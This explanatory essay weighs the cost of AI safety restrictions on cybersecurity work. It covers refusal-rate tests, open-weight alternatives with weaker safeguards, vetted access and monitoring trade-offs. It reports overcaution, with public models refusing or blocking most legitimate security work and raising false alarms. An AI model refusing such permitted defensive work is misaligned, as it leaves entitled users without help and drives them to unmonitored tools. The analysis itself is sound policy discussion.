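AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance or cost penalty of making a model safer. This penalty contributes to the capability gap between safer and riskier tools, so a high alignment tax gives users of a safer tool a reason to switch to a riskier one.

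Safety restrictions can make a model much less useful for certain cybersecurity work. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained from the same model to refuse less, completed 95%. Daybreak Blue, which switches off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its rate only to 2%, so nearly all of the refusals came from the model itself.

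The 1.5% comes from requests OpenAI chose that a cautious model is likely to refuse, so it doesn't mean that safeguards ruin 98.5% of all security work. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests a week and ten of them are of this kind. The tester loses about 5% of the answers, but the whole job fails if the other 190 requests were only preparation for those ten. Someone who reviews code for ordinary mistakes may lose nothing.

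The other disadvantages of models with safeguards are small, and on some measures these models do better. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same per token, so the public version isn't more expensive to use. In one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also tended to use more tokens.

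Developers could reduce the burden of safeguards on everyone by making them recognise harmless work more precisely. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms. Vetted access reduces the burden only for people who pass the vetting, and a new testing firm with skilled staff may fail because it registered less than a year ago.

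People who don't pass can turn to cheap open-weight models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two both open-weight. AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests on the open-weight models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, so its low price partly reflects lower quality. But a security researcher who wants help with one exploit may well choose a weaker model if the stronger one refuses.

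### Do restrictions help less careful suppliers?

Critics argue that restrictions mainly move demand to suppliers who take fewer precautions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is too late to keep the restricted capabilities from malicious people. In his view, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have reached the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or risky biology tasks in a safety organisation's evaluation. Customers who switch from Claude to such a model leave a service that can detect misuse for one that may have no monitoring.

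Restrictions also give a few companies a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. When the US government allowed only American organisations to use Mythos 5 in June, European hospitals that wanted similar help had a good reason to look at Chinese open-weight models.

The case for restrictions is that most people won't go to much trouble to get around them, and that doing so takes time. Of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, the only one that reported no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking. That is one organisation's opinion of its own policy, and it might have missed AI use on people's phones. Still, blocking early may work better than blocking after people have formed habits.

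The restrictions aren't moot, at least for now, because a gap of several months leaves time for thousands of repairs. AISI also warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. The critics are right, though, that a restriction only postpones the problem if there is no plan for when the gap closes.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all three aims alike. When someone with bad intentions moves from a restricted model to a weaker open-weight one, they can do less damage, so even imperfect restrictions help. When an office worker moves from a blocked chatbot to an obscure one with poor security, the data is in more danger. Whether a data rule helps overall depends on how many people switch and how much worse their new tool is, as in the net-harm formula. An engineer who switches to an agent without checks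 makes supervision worse, even if the new agent is less capable.

A rule that serves one aim can also harm another. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its verification programme so that it can detect misuse. A bank that uses the programme to test its systems therefore has to store details of its weaknesses with an outside company, unless it qualifies for an exemption. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers would keep those details inside, but no AI company could then notice if an employee misused the model, so the bank would have to do the monitoring itself.

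When employers and regulators restrict a tool to protect data, the evidence favours offering a good substitute, since ordinary users switch so readily. A restriction meant to prevent catastrophic misuse can be worthwhile even if it annoys most of the people it affects, provided that defenders get access early and use the time. But it is sometimes possible to avoid annoying legitimate defenders for no benefit. A hospital that wants its servers repaired doesn't need to use Mythos directly if a scanner can provide the repairs, so it has little reason to look for a model with weaker safeguards. A testing firm that has to prove a flaw is dangerous still needs the model itself, so the speed and fairness of the vetting matter most to it.
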